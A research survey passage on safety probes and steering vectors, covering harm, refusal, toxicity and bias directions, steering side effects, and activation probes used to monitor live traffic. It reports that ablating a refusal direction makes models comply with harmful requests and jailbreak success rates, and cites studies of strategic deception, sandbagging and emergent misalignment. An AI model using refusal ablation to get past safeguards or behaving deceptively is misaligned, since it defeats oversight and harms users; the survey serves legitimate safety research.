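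Steering by subtracting the main direction raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%, but somewhat reduced general ability. This is puzzling because Arditi and colleagues had found that removing a harmful-minus-harmless direction makes models comply with harmful requests, which should make replies less safe. One possible explanation is that the sign of the main direction of such a matrix is arbitrary, so subtracting it may have pushed activations towards harm and triggered refusals. Another is that the steered model misread the requests and gave useless answers, which a safety classifier would rate as safe. The effect also depended on the model and where steering was applied. Steering cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50% on Llama but left it at 100% on Qwen2 7B, and steering in Llama's residual stream brought no consistent improvement.

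### Seven kinds of harm during training

Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), used more data and reached a different conclusion. They built difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model. They computed each direction from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts.

The AUROCs were very high even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. A random network gives different words different activations, so a direction can separate two sets of prompts by vocabulary alone. Rewriting the test prompts with different words lowered the early AUROCs for some kinds of harm from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. Maruyama and Pace also used the altered prompts from Wang and colleagues, in which harmless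 requests keep the wording of harmful ones. On these, the random network scored near chance and the AUROC mostly rose with training, which is much better evidence that the trained model computes something about harm.

The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed close together, privacy stayed apart, and hate speech and discrimination usually fell in between. Some of this structure was present at random initialisation, so it must partly reflect shared vocabulary. The structure changed most in the first 100,000 training steps and remained fairly stable afterwards.

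Each direction also overlapped with a "general harm" direction, but that one was derived from a balanced mixture of the same seven kinds. If seven directions have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of $c$, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+6c)/7}$ with their average. This is 0.38 even when all seven are at right angles, and 0.76 when $c$ is 0.5. Comparisons between pairs of the seven directions are therefore more informative.

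The largest single shift came when the base model was fine-tuned on example replies, which brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. Refusal could explain this, because learning to refuse all seven kinds of request would add the same component to every direction. But refusal can't be the whole signal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) applied a harmful-intent direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the chat version and got an AUROC of 0.922. The reverse transfer gave 0.889. Much of what separates the prompts therefore exists before chat training, though the results from OLMo's random weights suggest that some of it may be vocabulary.

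Neither harm-category study tests whether a weapons probe ranks weapons requests above scam requests. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes by taking the highest score, and Maruyama and Pace tested all seven directions on the same general sets of harmful prompts. Training a probe against ordinary instructions does not train it to distinguish one harm from another. The harm-category readout in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* was trained to make that distinction and made it well.

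### Toxicity probes without a comparison

No published study appears to have run a toxicity probe and a harmfulness or refusal probe on the same prompts and reported their correlation, their cosine similarity or how well each predicts the other's labels. The OLMo study comes closest because it includes hate speech, but a politely worded request for hate speech is harmful without being toxic.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained probes on eight policy areas, prompt injection and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts containing subtle hate speech. Despite the title, they chose a layer and fitted a direction separately for each area, and they report no transfer between areas.

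The toxicity probes were among the weakest. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, was 0.749, compared with 0.991 for finance. Flagging every text would score 0.67 on a test set that is half toxic. Ermellino and colleagues suggest that a single linear direction only partly captures subtle toxicity. That may be right, but their largest model had only about three billion parameters, and larger models might represent subtle toxicity better.

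A weak probe also makes a future comparison harder to interpret. If a toxicity probe had a reliability of 0.5 and a harmfulness probe 0.9, their scores would correlate at only 0.67 even if the constructs were identical. ToxiGen's disguised hostility towards groups is also closer to social bias than an insult such as "you are an idiot", so a probe trained on it could differ from a probe for insults even though both are called toxicity probes. Either could respond to the mere mention of a group, as Klein's did.

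Ermellino and colleagues also describe a causal test: they subtracted the probe's direction from an activation and ran the same probe on the result. Subtracting $\alpha$ units of the direction always lowers the score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, whatever the direction represents. The probe's switch from "unsafe" to "safe" therefore follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

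### Biases that refusals hide

Bias is hard to measure separately from refusal, even in a model's replies. Suppose a model refuses 80% of questions that invite a stereotype and gives the stereotyped answer to 60% of the rest. Only 12% of its replies are then stereotyped, the same rate as for a model that refuses nothing and gives the stereotyped answer to 12% of the questions.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, tried to separate the two by suppressing refusal. They wrote 4,800 questions, each of which asks which of ten groups is most likely to fit a role, such as "a promotable employee" or "a healthcare scammer". They computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had, and ablated or subtracted it while ten models answered. The table gives the share of questions that four of the models answered by naming exactly one group:

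| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 99.98% |
| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |

A question counted as answered if any of the repeated attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. When they answered, all ten models chose some groups far more often than the 10% expected from an even spread. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, picked "American" as the strong job candidate about 91% of the time. Some models also repeatedly linked particular groups to crime or violence.

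Himelstein and colleagues offer several reasons to think the preferences existed before steering and were not created by it. A language model found no social bias in the prompts used to derive the refusal direction. Directions from different samples of those prompts also led to similar answers, whereas two runs of the same jailbreak attack produced clearly different preferences. The similar answers are good evidence of reliability, but near-identical directions would share any distortion they introduced.

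They also compared scores on BBQ, the bias benchmark, before and after steering. The scores hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence that steering doesn't affect bias, because the refusal rate on ambiguous questions also changed little, from 73% to 69%.

In another check, activations for favoured answers clustered separately from those for other answers, even without steering. But the favoured answers name different groups from the others, so the clusters may only reflect which group's name appears. In Llama 2 7B, the clusters were clearest in the first layer, which fits that explanation.

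The even spread is also a questionable standard. A model that picks "American" for every role, including "a person who drinks water", may just be more likely to output that word. The question set includes neutral roles like this one, so a better measure of stereotyping would be how much a model's choices change between neutral and loaded roles. That measure would still rely on questions that openly ask for a preference, and a model could pass them while writing different references for Anna and Daniel.

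### One score under two names

Himelstein and colleagues also used the refusal direction to compare benchmarks. They took 128 prompts from each benchmark, computed the cosine similarity between each prompt's activation and the refusal direction at every layer of Llama 2 7B, and averaged the results. Their own questions had a higher average similarity than those from any existing bias benchmark they tested.

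The main text treats this number as a sign of how far refusals conceal a model's answers, while the appendix describes the same calculation as a way to "quantify the harmfulness" of the benchmarks. This is the jangle fallacy, since a single score is used as evidence about the model's behaviour in one place and about the content of the questions in another. This direction uses no refusal labels, like the usual refusal direction, so its construction gives no reason to prefer either name.

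One way to decide between them is to compare two models in the table above. Llama 2 7B answered about 20% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered about 92% of the same questions. A harmfulness score should be high in both models, while a refusal score should be much lower in Llama 3.1. Raw cosines from two models aren't comparable, but a researcher could express each as a position between that model's averages for harmful and harmless prompts. "Harmfulness" would be the better name if the position barely changed between the models, and "refusal" would be better if it fell with the refusal rate.

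### Gender, race and religion

Researchers routinely build a separate direction for each kind of social bias, but apparently no one has published the cosine similarities between gender, race and religion directions in a chat model, or tested whether a probe for one detects the others.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) builds its directions from pairs of phrases, such as "He is" and "She is" for gender or "Black person" and "White person" for race. It subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the main direction of variation among the differences. The gender direction is called a bias direction, but it separates mentions of men from mentions of women. A model needs that distinction to use pronouns correctly, so a strong score along it isn't evidence of unfair treatment.

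*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) targets bias more directly by contrasting prompts that encourage the desired answer to a BBQ question with prompts that discourage it. It built one vector for each of eight social categories in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 300 prompt pairs per vector. The prompts all share BBQ's format, so the vectors could resemble one another even if the model handled each kind of bias separately.

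Crossing the two methods with the kinds of bias would make a useful small matrix. A gender direction from phrases should agree with a gender direction from BBQ more than with a race direction from phrases. If it didn't, the method would matter more than the kind of bias, as it did for the bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compared types of bias inside a model, but it studied the errors that AI judges make when they grade answers, not social bias. It found that two such types became easier to separate in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that each took up about three to five directions at layer 25. If social biases are similar, one direction per category won't fully capture them.

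### A general factor for bad behaviour

The overlaps among these concepts could have a simpler cause. A general factor is one underlying variable that influences many measures at once, as practical experience might raise scores on every mechanical and electrical test. For safety probes, it would be a single "badness" signal $G$, and the score of probe $k$ on a prompt would be

$$s_k = \lambda_k G + u_k,$$

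where $\lambda_k$ is the probe's loading and $u_k$ is everything particular to that probe. If the scores are standardised and the $u_k$ are unrelated, two probes correlate at the product of their loadings.

A one-factor model of four probes can be tested by splitting the probes into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations. The product should be the same for all three ways of pairing them. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for harmfulness, 0.8 for refusal, 0.6 for toxicity and 0.5 for bias. Harmfulness and refusal then correlate at 0.72 and toxicity and bias at 0.30, giving a product of 0.216. Pairing harmfulness with toxicity (0.54) and refusal with bias (0.40) also gives 0.216, as does the remaining pairing. But if the toxicity and bias probes both respond to group names, their correlation might be 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then be 0.36, and one factor would no longer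 explain the scores.

Nobody seems to have run this test on activations. Shah and colleagues studied only different kinds of harmful request, each contrasted with ordinary instructions, so their low-rank result can't show whether refusal, toxicity and bias share the same factor.

Behavioural studies often find a dominant factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied factor analysis to responses to harmful prompts and found a main factor roughly seven times as large as the next. The paper concludes that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. However, if some models are more cautious than others overall, refusals of different harms will be correlated across models even if each model handles the harms separately.

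*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, and one factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Strategic deception had the highest loading, at 0.963, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had the lowest positive one, at 0.232. The paper also cites an internal consistency of 0.978 as evidence of a common construct, but this is weak evidence because 37 measures with an average correlation of only 0.3 would give 0.94. Self-preservation was the exception, with correlations with other behaviours as low as −0.26, though 24 models are too few to distinguish that from zero. General capability could also produce such a factor, as model size apparently did in Kearns's leaderboard data.

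*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports three factors among the traits of fine-tuned models. Narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk-seeking occurred together in all three model families it studied. The three factors are weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem, because varimax rotation forces factors to be uncorrelated and can split a general factor among them. The analysis also excluded refusal of harmful requests as a safety behaviour rather than a personality trait.

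Evidence from model activations leans against a single factor. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compared the refusal direction with the "assistant axis", the difference between activations when a model keeps its default persona and when a prompt disrupts it. The cosines were −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B. These are larger in size than the refusal direction's cosines with a random direction, which were at most 0.042, but they would be large and positive if refusing were mostly a matter of being the well-behaved assistant. Directions for different kinds of refusal also align weakly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, directions for refused harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts had an average cosine of about 0.10 in one comparison, despite a shared baseline. Scores on these directions could still be correlated even though the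 cosines are low.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) also tested transfer in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on six kinds of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If there is a general factor, a model that behaves worse should also describe itself as worse.

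Three of the six models fitted that prediction. After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, they chose the description of a misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the description of an aligned AI, even though they gave at least one harmful reply to 65% to 97% of the questions when each was asked ten times. Their self-ratings for misalignment still rose from 0.04 before the training to between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two measures weren't wholly unrelated.

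Weckauff and colleagues trained one probe to detect harmful replies and another to detect when a model describes itself as misaligned. Each probe also worked on the other fine-tuned models, but neither reliably detected the behavior the other probe was trained on. The difference-of-means directions for the two behaviors were nearly orthogonal.

The probes came from different tasks, however. The harm probe used activations from replies to questions about sensitive topics, while the self-assessment probe used activations from ratings and short choices. These were averaged over the reply, so the second probe may have picked up the chosen word or number, which would explain why its AUROC was above 0.9 from an early layer. The transfer could therefore have failed because the tasks differed, even if the concepts did not. The near-zero cosines also appeared in all six models, including the three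 whose behaviour matched their self-descriptions, so they can't explain the mismatch in the other three. That mismatch is better evidence against a single factor than the probe results are.

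## What else changes when one concept is steered?

Steering gives researchers another way to fill in a matrix. Each row is a concept they steer and each column is a behaviour they measure. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the entry for steering concept $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ as

$$T_{i\to j} = B_j^{(i)} - B_j,$$

where $B_j$ is the model's ordinary score for behaviour $j$ and $B_j^{(i)}$ is its score while the researcher steers along the direction for $i$. A large change on the diagonal, where the steered concept and the measured behaviour match, is convergent evidence that the direction has the right name. Small changes elsewhere in the row are discriminant evidence.

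Unlike a table of correlations, this matrix needn't be symmetric. Suppressing refusal might make a model more biased even if reducing bias doesn't affect its refusals. A small off-diagonal entry is also weak evidence that steering is specific to one concept when the diagonal entry is small, because the vector may have little effect on anything.

If steering is weak enough that behaviour changes in proportion to its strength $\alpha$, the entry for steering direction $v_i$ and behaviour $j$ is about $\alpha\, g_j \cdot v_i$. Here $g_j$ is the gradient of behaviour $j$, the direction in which a small push increases that behaviour fastest. The cosine between steering directions $v_i$ and $v_j$ therefore predicts the side effect only to the extent that $v_j$ points the same way as $g_j$. Raj studied seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, in four chat models and found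 that cosines predicted side effects only modestly.

### A matrix for safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured the side effects of steering across nine perspectives on safety, using 18 datasets. Their main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination and reduce bias in each model. The methods differ in how they find a direction and in whether they ablate or add it.

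Two formulas summarise the results. Let $y_d$ and $y'_d$ be the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the datasets for the steered concept and $Q$ the datasets for everything else. Then

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}, \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d\in Q}(y'_d-y_d)^2}.$$

If steering raises a bias score from 0.80 to 0.84, it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.2. If the scores on two other tests change by 0.03 and −0.04, the entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, about 0.035. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as harms.

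Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by the room left for improvement, because the same gain is harder when a model already does well. They report side effects as raw changes, because the same division would distort them. A one-point change on a test where the model scores 99% would count as much as a 100-point change on a test where it scores 0%.

The table gives the entanglement in percentage points for the three models and five methods together. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

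| Steered | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Reasoning | Honesty and facts | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to treat the chatbot as a friend, changed most in two of the three rows. Harmful changes made up 84% of the total entanglement, measured in squared changes. Some individual changes were far larger than these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by as much as 76%, and suppressing refusal cut scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

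The refusal row probably understates what happens when the steering works, because it combines all five methods. On validation prompts, two of them made models comply with 54% to 80% of harmful requests, while the other three never raised compliance above 7%.

### Refusal and two kinds of bias

Siu and colleagues measured implicit bias with BBQ. They measured explicit bias by asking whether the model agreed with toxic statements about groups from ToxiGen. Ermellino and colleagues had used ToxiGen to train toxicity probes, so the same dataset has been used to study both toxicity and bias. The effect of refusal steering on explicit bias is therefore the closest evidence here of its effect on toxicity.

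Siu and colleagues removed prompts tagged as hate speech or stereotyping before building the refusal direction. If they had kept those prompts, steering refusal could have affected bias only because the direction was built partly from prompts about bias. With the prompts removed, a side effect on bias is better evidence that refusal and bias are linked inside the model. The result is also narrower, because a refusal direction built from a wider set of harmful prompts might affect bias more.

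Suppressing refusal made explicit bias much worse in Llama but had a negligible effect on it in Qwen. If refusal and explicit bias were a single signal, explicit bias should have changed in both models. The Qwen result is good evidence that the two are separate signals in that model, but the Llama result could have several causes.

In Qwen, some conditional steering interventions improved implicit bias but made explicit bias worse. Conditional steering acts only on prompts that resemble the target data. This result is a reason not to average the two scores into a single "bias" score, although bias steering was weak throughout, with an effectiveness below 20%.

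Another experiment steered models towards better moral judgment. In Llama, two of the steering methods improved moral judgment but worsened both kinds of bias. If a single "badness" factor were behind both moral judgment and bias, bias should have decreased as moral judgment improved.

Bias steering changed refusal by only 0.7 points, but this is not strong evidence that bias and refusal are distinct. The benchmark measures refusal only on harmful requests, and the models already refused more than 95% of those. If bias and refusal shared a signal, making a model less biased should make it refuse more, but refusal had almost no room to rise. Harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses would be a better test.

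### Four concepts that clearly differ

The past tense and positive sentiment are clearly different constructs, so if steering one changes the other, that isn't evidence that they are the same. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

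One study trained several types of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models. The features looked well separated by correlational measures. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features.

Then they steered. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the final layer measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when they steered the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

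$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|},$$

where $j$ runs only over values of the other concepts. Selectivity asks whether a feature moves only its target, and independence asks whether only that feature moves the target. If steering changes "past tense" by 3 and the values of other concepts by a total of 6, selectivity is 0.5. The sum leaves out the target, so a score can exceed 1.

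The table gives the mean selectivity, with the best value in brackets:

| Type of autoencoder | Correlation between labels | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

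Mean independence was similar, between 0.23 and 0.76. Even the low scores can reflect some selectivity, because the sum covers many changes. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so if each value counts separately, the sum covers seven to nine changes. A feature that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, and one that scored 0.29 would move its target at least twice as much as it moved the other values on average. The features do move their targets more than other values, but they are much less selective than the correlational measures suggested.

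Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. Selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the correlation between labels went from 0.1 to 0.9.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more). Each feature moves several concepts on its own, so interference between features isn't the cause of the changes in other concepts either. The proportional rule also predicts that the effects add, since $g_j\cdot(v_1+v_2)$ is the sum of the two separate products, whether or not either vector is selective.

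Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may push a model into unusual states, and both models are small. The choice of features may also matter, because Mueller and colleagues mostly picked features that detect a concept in the input, and they cite earlier evidence that different features control it in the output. Regardless of these limitations, a change in B when A is steered does not show that A and B are the same.

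### Vectors that change refusals by accident

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for behaviours with no obvious connection to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and anti-LGBTQ views. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and recorded how quickly compliance with harmful requests rose or fell as the steering got stronger.

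Under one simple jailbreak, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in this effect between vectors in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest. In the largest model, vectors with a cosine 0.1 higher reduced compliance by about 19 more percentage points per unit of steering strength. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

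Raj found a much weaker link between cosines and side effects than Li and colleagues did. One likely reason is that Li's group tried many candidate refusal directions and kept the one that controlled refusal best, which should bring it closer to the gradient. Raj instead compared directions built from contrasting answers.

The anti-LGBTQ vector had a positive cosine with the refusal direction. Steering towards anti-LGBTQ views made models comply with fewer harmful requests, and in the Qwen models it also sharply increased refusals of harmless ones. The vector came from contrasting answers to questions about LGBTQ rights, so it may represent the harmfulness of a hostile answer as well as the view itself. Adding a representation of harmfulness to other prompts could produce refusals even if bias and refusal don't share a signal. The result also fits poorly with a general badness factor, under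 which a more bigoted model would be more willing to help with harm.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before steering. The average change in compliance shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The cosine predicts the side effect well, but most of the effect occurs even without a refusal component in the steering vector. Refusal may involve several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, or later layers may rebuild the missing component.

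Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published in August, used optimisation to find a better direction to remove. The edited vector had to restore refusals of harmful requests, keep its intended effect and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The first four rows of the table give average compliance with harmful requests across seven test conditions, most of them jailbreaks:

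| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Intended effect kept, learned direction removed | 105% | 88% | 113% |

Li and Kasneci conclude that the vectors contained a separable component that harmed safety. Another explanation is possible, because removing one direction from a vector can add a component along another. For example, removing the component of (1, 0) along (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. If that coordinate promotes refusal, the edited vector makes the model refuse more, even though the original had no effect on refusal. Both Qwen models complied less often than they did without steering, so something like this probably happened.

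Li and Kasneci found vectors that change corrigibility or power-seeking while leaving harmful compliance at or below roughly its normal level. This supports discriminant validity, because it would be very hard to do if the measures of these behaviours and of refusal all tracked one signal. But the separation isn't automatic, since the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused rose by 13 percentage points when they dropped the limit on false refusals for one vector.

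### When the side effect is larger than the main effect

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues audited a method that applies steering during training. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination. Developers add the vector while fine-tuning a model on data that displays the trait, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. They remove the vector before using the model.

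The hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination. At the highest steering strength, compliance with harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above in all three. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and coherence declined little. A developer who checked only MMLU, coherence and hallucination would have missed the drop in compliance, which was the largest change.

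The "hallucination" vector looks misnamed in these results, possibly because of how the model was trained and how the trait was scored. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on that data and with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may have protected the model from this damage without representing refusal. The trait score may also have been too close to its ceiling to show a real decline, because most of the safety change happened while the score was still above 96%.

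The effect of steering with the sycophancy vector on safety depended on the test. In Qwen2.5 14B, between the lowest and highest steering strengths, one benchmark didn't change, another improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. The columns of a steering matrix therefore also have method variance, meaning the scores depend partly on the test used. Each result came from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

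### Three explanations for a side effect

If steering concept A changes behaviour B, the two measures may share a signal, so steering one means steering the other. A and B may instead be distinct but causally linked, as when a drug that reduces anxiety also improves sleep. Or steering may have damaged the model, and the measured change in B may be a result of that damage.

The case for a shared signal is better here than it is with ordinary correlations. Two probes can correlate because harmful prompts tend to get refused, but steering changes the activations while the prompts stay the same. Any change in B must therefore run through the model. The results of Mueller and colleagues are the main argument on the other side, since the same thing happens with tense and sentiment. Different experiments can help to tell the explanations apart:

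| Experiment | Shared signal | A affects B | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer equally hard along a meaningless direction | B changes much less | B changes much less | B changes about as much |
| Reverse the steering | Change in B reverses | Change in B reverses | B gets worse both ways |
| Test unrelated abilities | Little change | Little change | Scores fall |
| Steer B and measure A | A changes in proportion | A may not change | Unrelated scores fall again |
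| Steer A but hold B's signal at its normal value | Both effects disappear | Only the effect on B disappears | Most of the damage remains |

Steering can damage a model's output in general, and this damage can look like a change of opinion. In the standard steering runs of Siu and colleagues, 67% of Llama's answers to political questions weren't one of the two allowed options. Counting those answers would have mixed broken formatting with political views, so they compared the probabilities of the two allowed options. Reasoning scores hardly changed in their study, which is evidence against damage as the main cause of the other changes. They had also discarded settings that disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

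However, a capability test can miss damage. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks within a fixed limit, then checked each choice on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the choices stayed within the limit and had their intended effect on the new data, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Even choices that passed could harm abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

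Random directions are a useful comparison because steering along them can also change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the steering strengths. The intended direction shifted it by 18 to 34 points more than the random one did, so the main effect was real, but a side effect of 7 points in that experiment would have been indistinguishable from the effect of a random direction.

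Random directions are also a weak control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a task's own steering vector with vectors of the same length for other tasks. In Llama, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.54, three of the others had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random direction had an effect of 0.18. With only the random direction as a control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task. Raj's controls include directions from shuffled labels and directions matched for how much they disturb unrelated outputs. The real vectors clearly outperformed these controls.

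*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of controlling a model. Stronger effects on the target generally came with larger side effects. But some weak steering improved unrelated scores, and reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains, which wouldn't happen if the side effects were only general damage. Testing the reversed direction needs no extra vectors.

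A researcher can put numbers on this by splitting the side effect at strength $\alpha$ into two parts:

$$T_{\text{reversing}} = \frac{T(\alpha)-T(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{same}} = \frac{T(\alpha)+T(-\alpha)}{2}.$$

Li and Kasneci report enough results to try it. Averaging the changes in harmful compliance over their seven test conditions gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Negative steering | Positive steering | Reversing part | Same-sign part |
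|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −11.5 | +14.2 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −5.7 | +25.6 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.0 | +23.9 | 7.5 | 16.4 |

In the smaller Qwen model, nearly all of the side effect depends on which way the model is steered. In Llama, steering either way made the model less safe, which looks more like damage to its ability to refuse. The Llama figures should be read with caution because compliance started at 1.5%, so it could hardly fall, and because averaging three behaviours could hide reversals if the vectors pushed in different directions. Still, the same kind of side effect may have different causes in different models.

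Neither a random direction nor a reversal can distinguish a shared signal from a causal link. For that, the researcher needs both rows of the matrix. If steering either concept only moves one shared signal, each entry is the amount the steering moves the signal multiplied by the behaviour's sensitivity to it. The four entries must then satisfy

$$T_{A\to A}\,T_{B\to B} = T_{A\to B}\,T_{B\to A}.$$

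Suppose suppressing refusal changes the refusal score by 40 points and the bias score by 10, and steering on bias changes the bias score by 8. If both scores depend on a single signal, steering on bias should change the refusal score by 40 × 8 / 10 = 32 points. If it changed by only 2 points, a causal effect of refusal on bias would be a much better explanation. This test assumes that effects are roughly proportional and that no score is close to its limit, so it wouldn't work with the refusal measure in *SteeringSafety*.

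Holding B's signal fixed while steering A is more direct, but it relies on a readout of B whose trustworthiness is often in doubt. A task in which A and B call for different answers avoids this problem, as Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion task did for harmfulness and refusal. The choice of B also matters, because it is much easier for a harmfulness vector to leave a model's arithmetic unchanged than its over-refusals. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) recommends measuring properties closely related to the target and checking that they remain unchanged on new kinds of prompt.

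## How should a set of safety probes be checked before their scores are used as separate evidence?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run activation probes on live traffic. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues developed probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe built at Anthropic to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads Claude's activations at every layer while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Over a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

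Anthropic has since given its probes more names. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists three categories of cyber misuse that its probes monitor: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and usually legitimate work such as finding vulnerabilities. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic for anything "cyber related" before a trained classifier helps decide what to block. Calling the probe's target "cyber related" implies only that it detects a topic, which is easier to defend than a claim that it detects harm.

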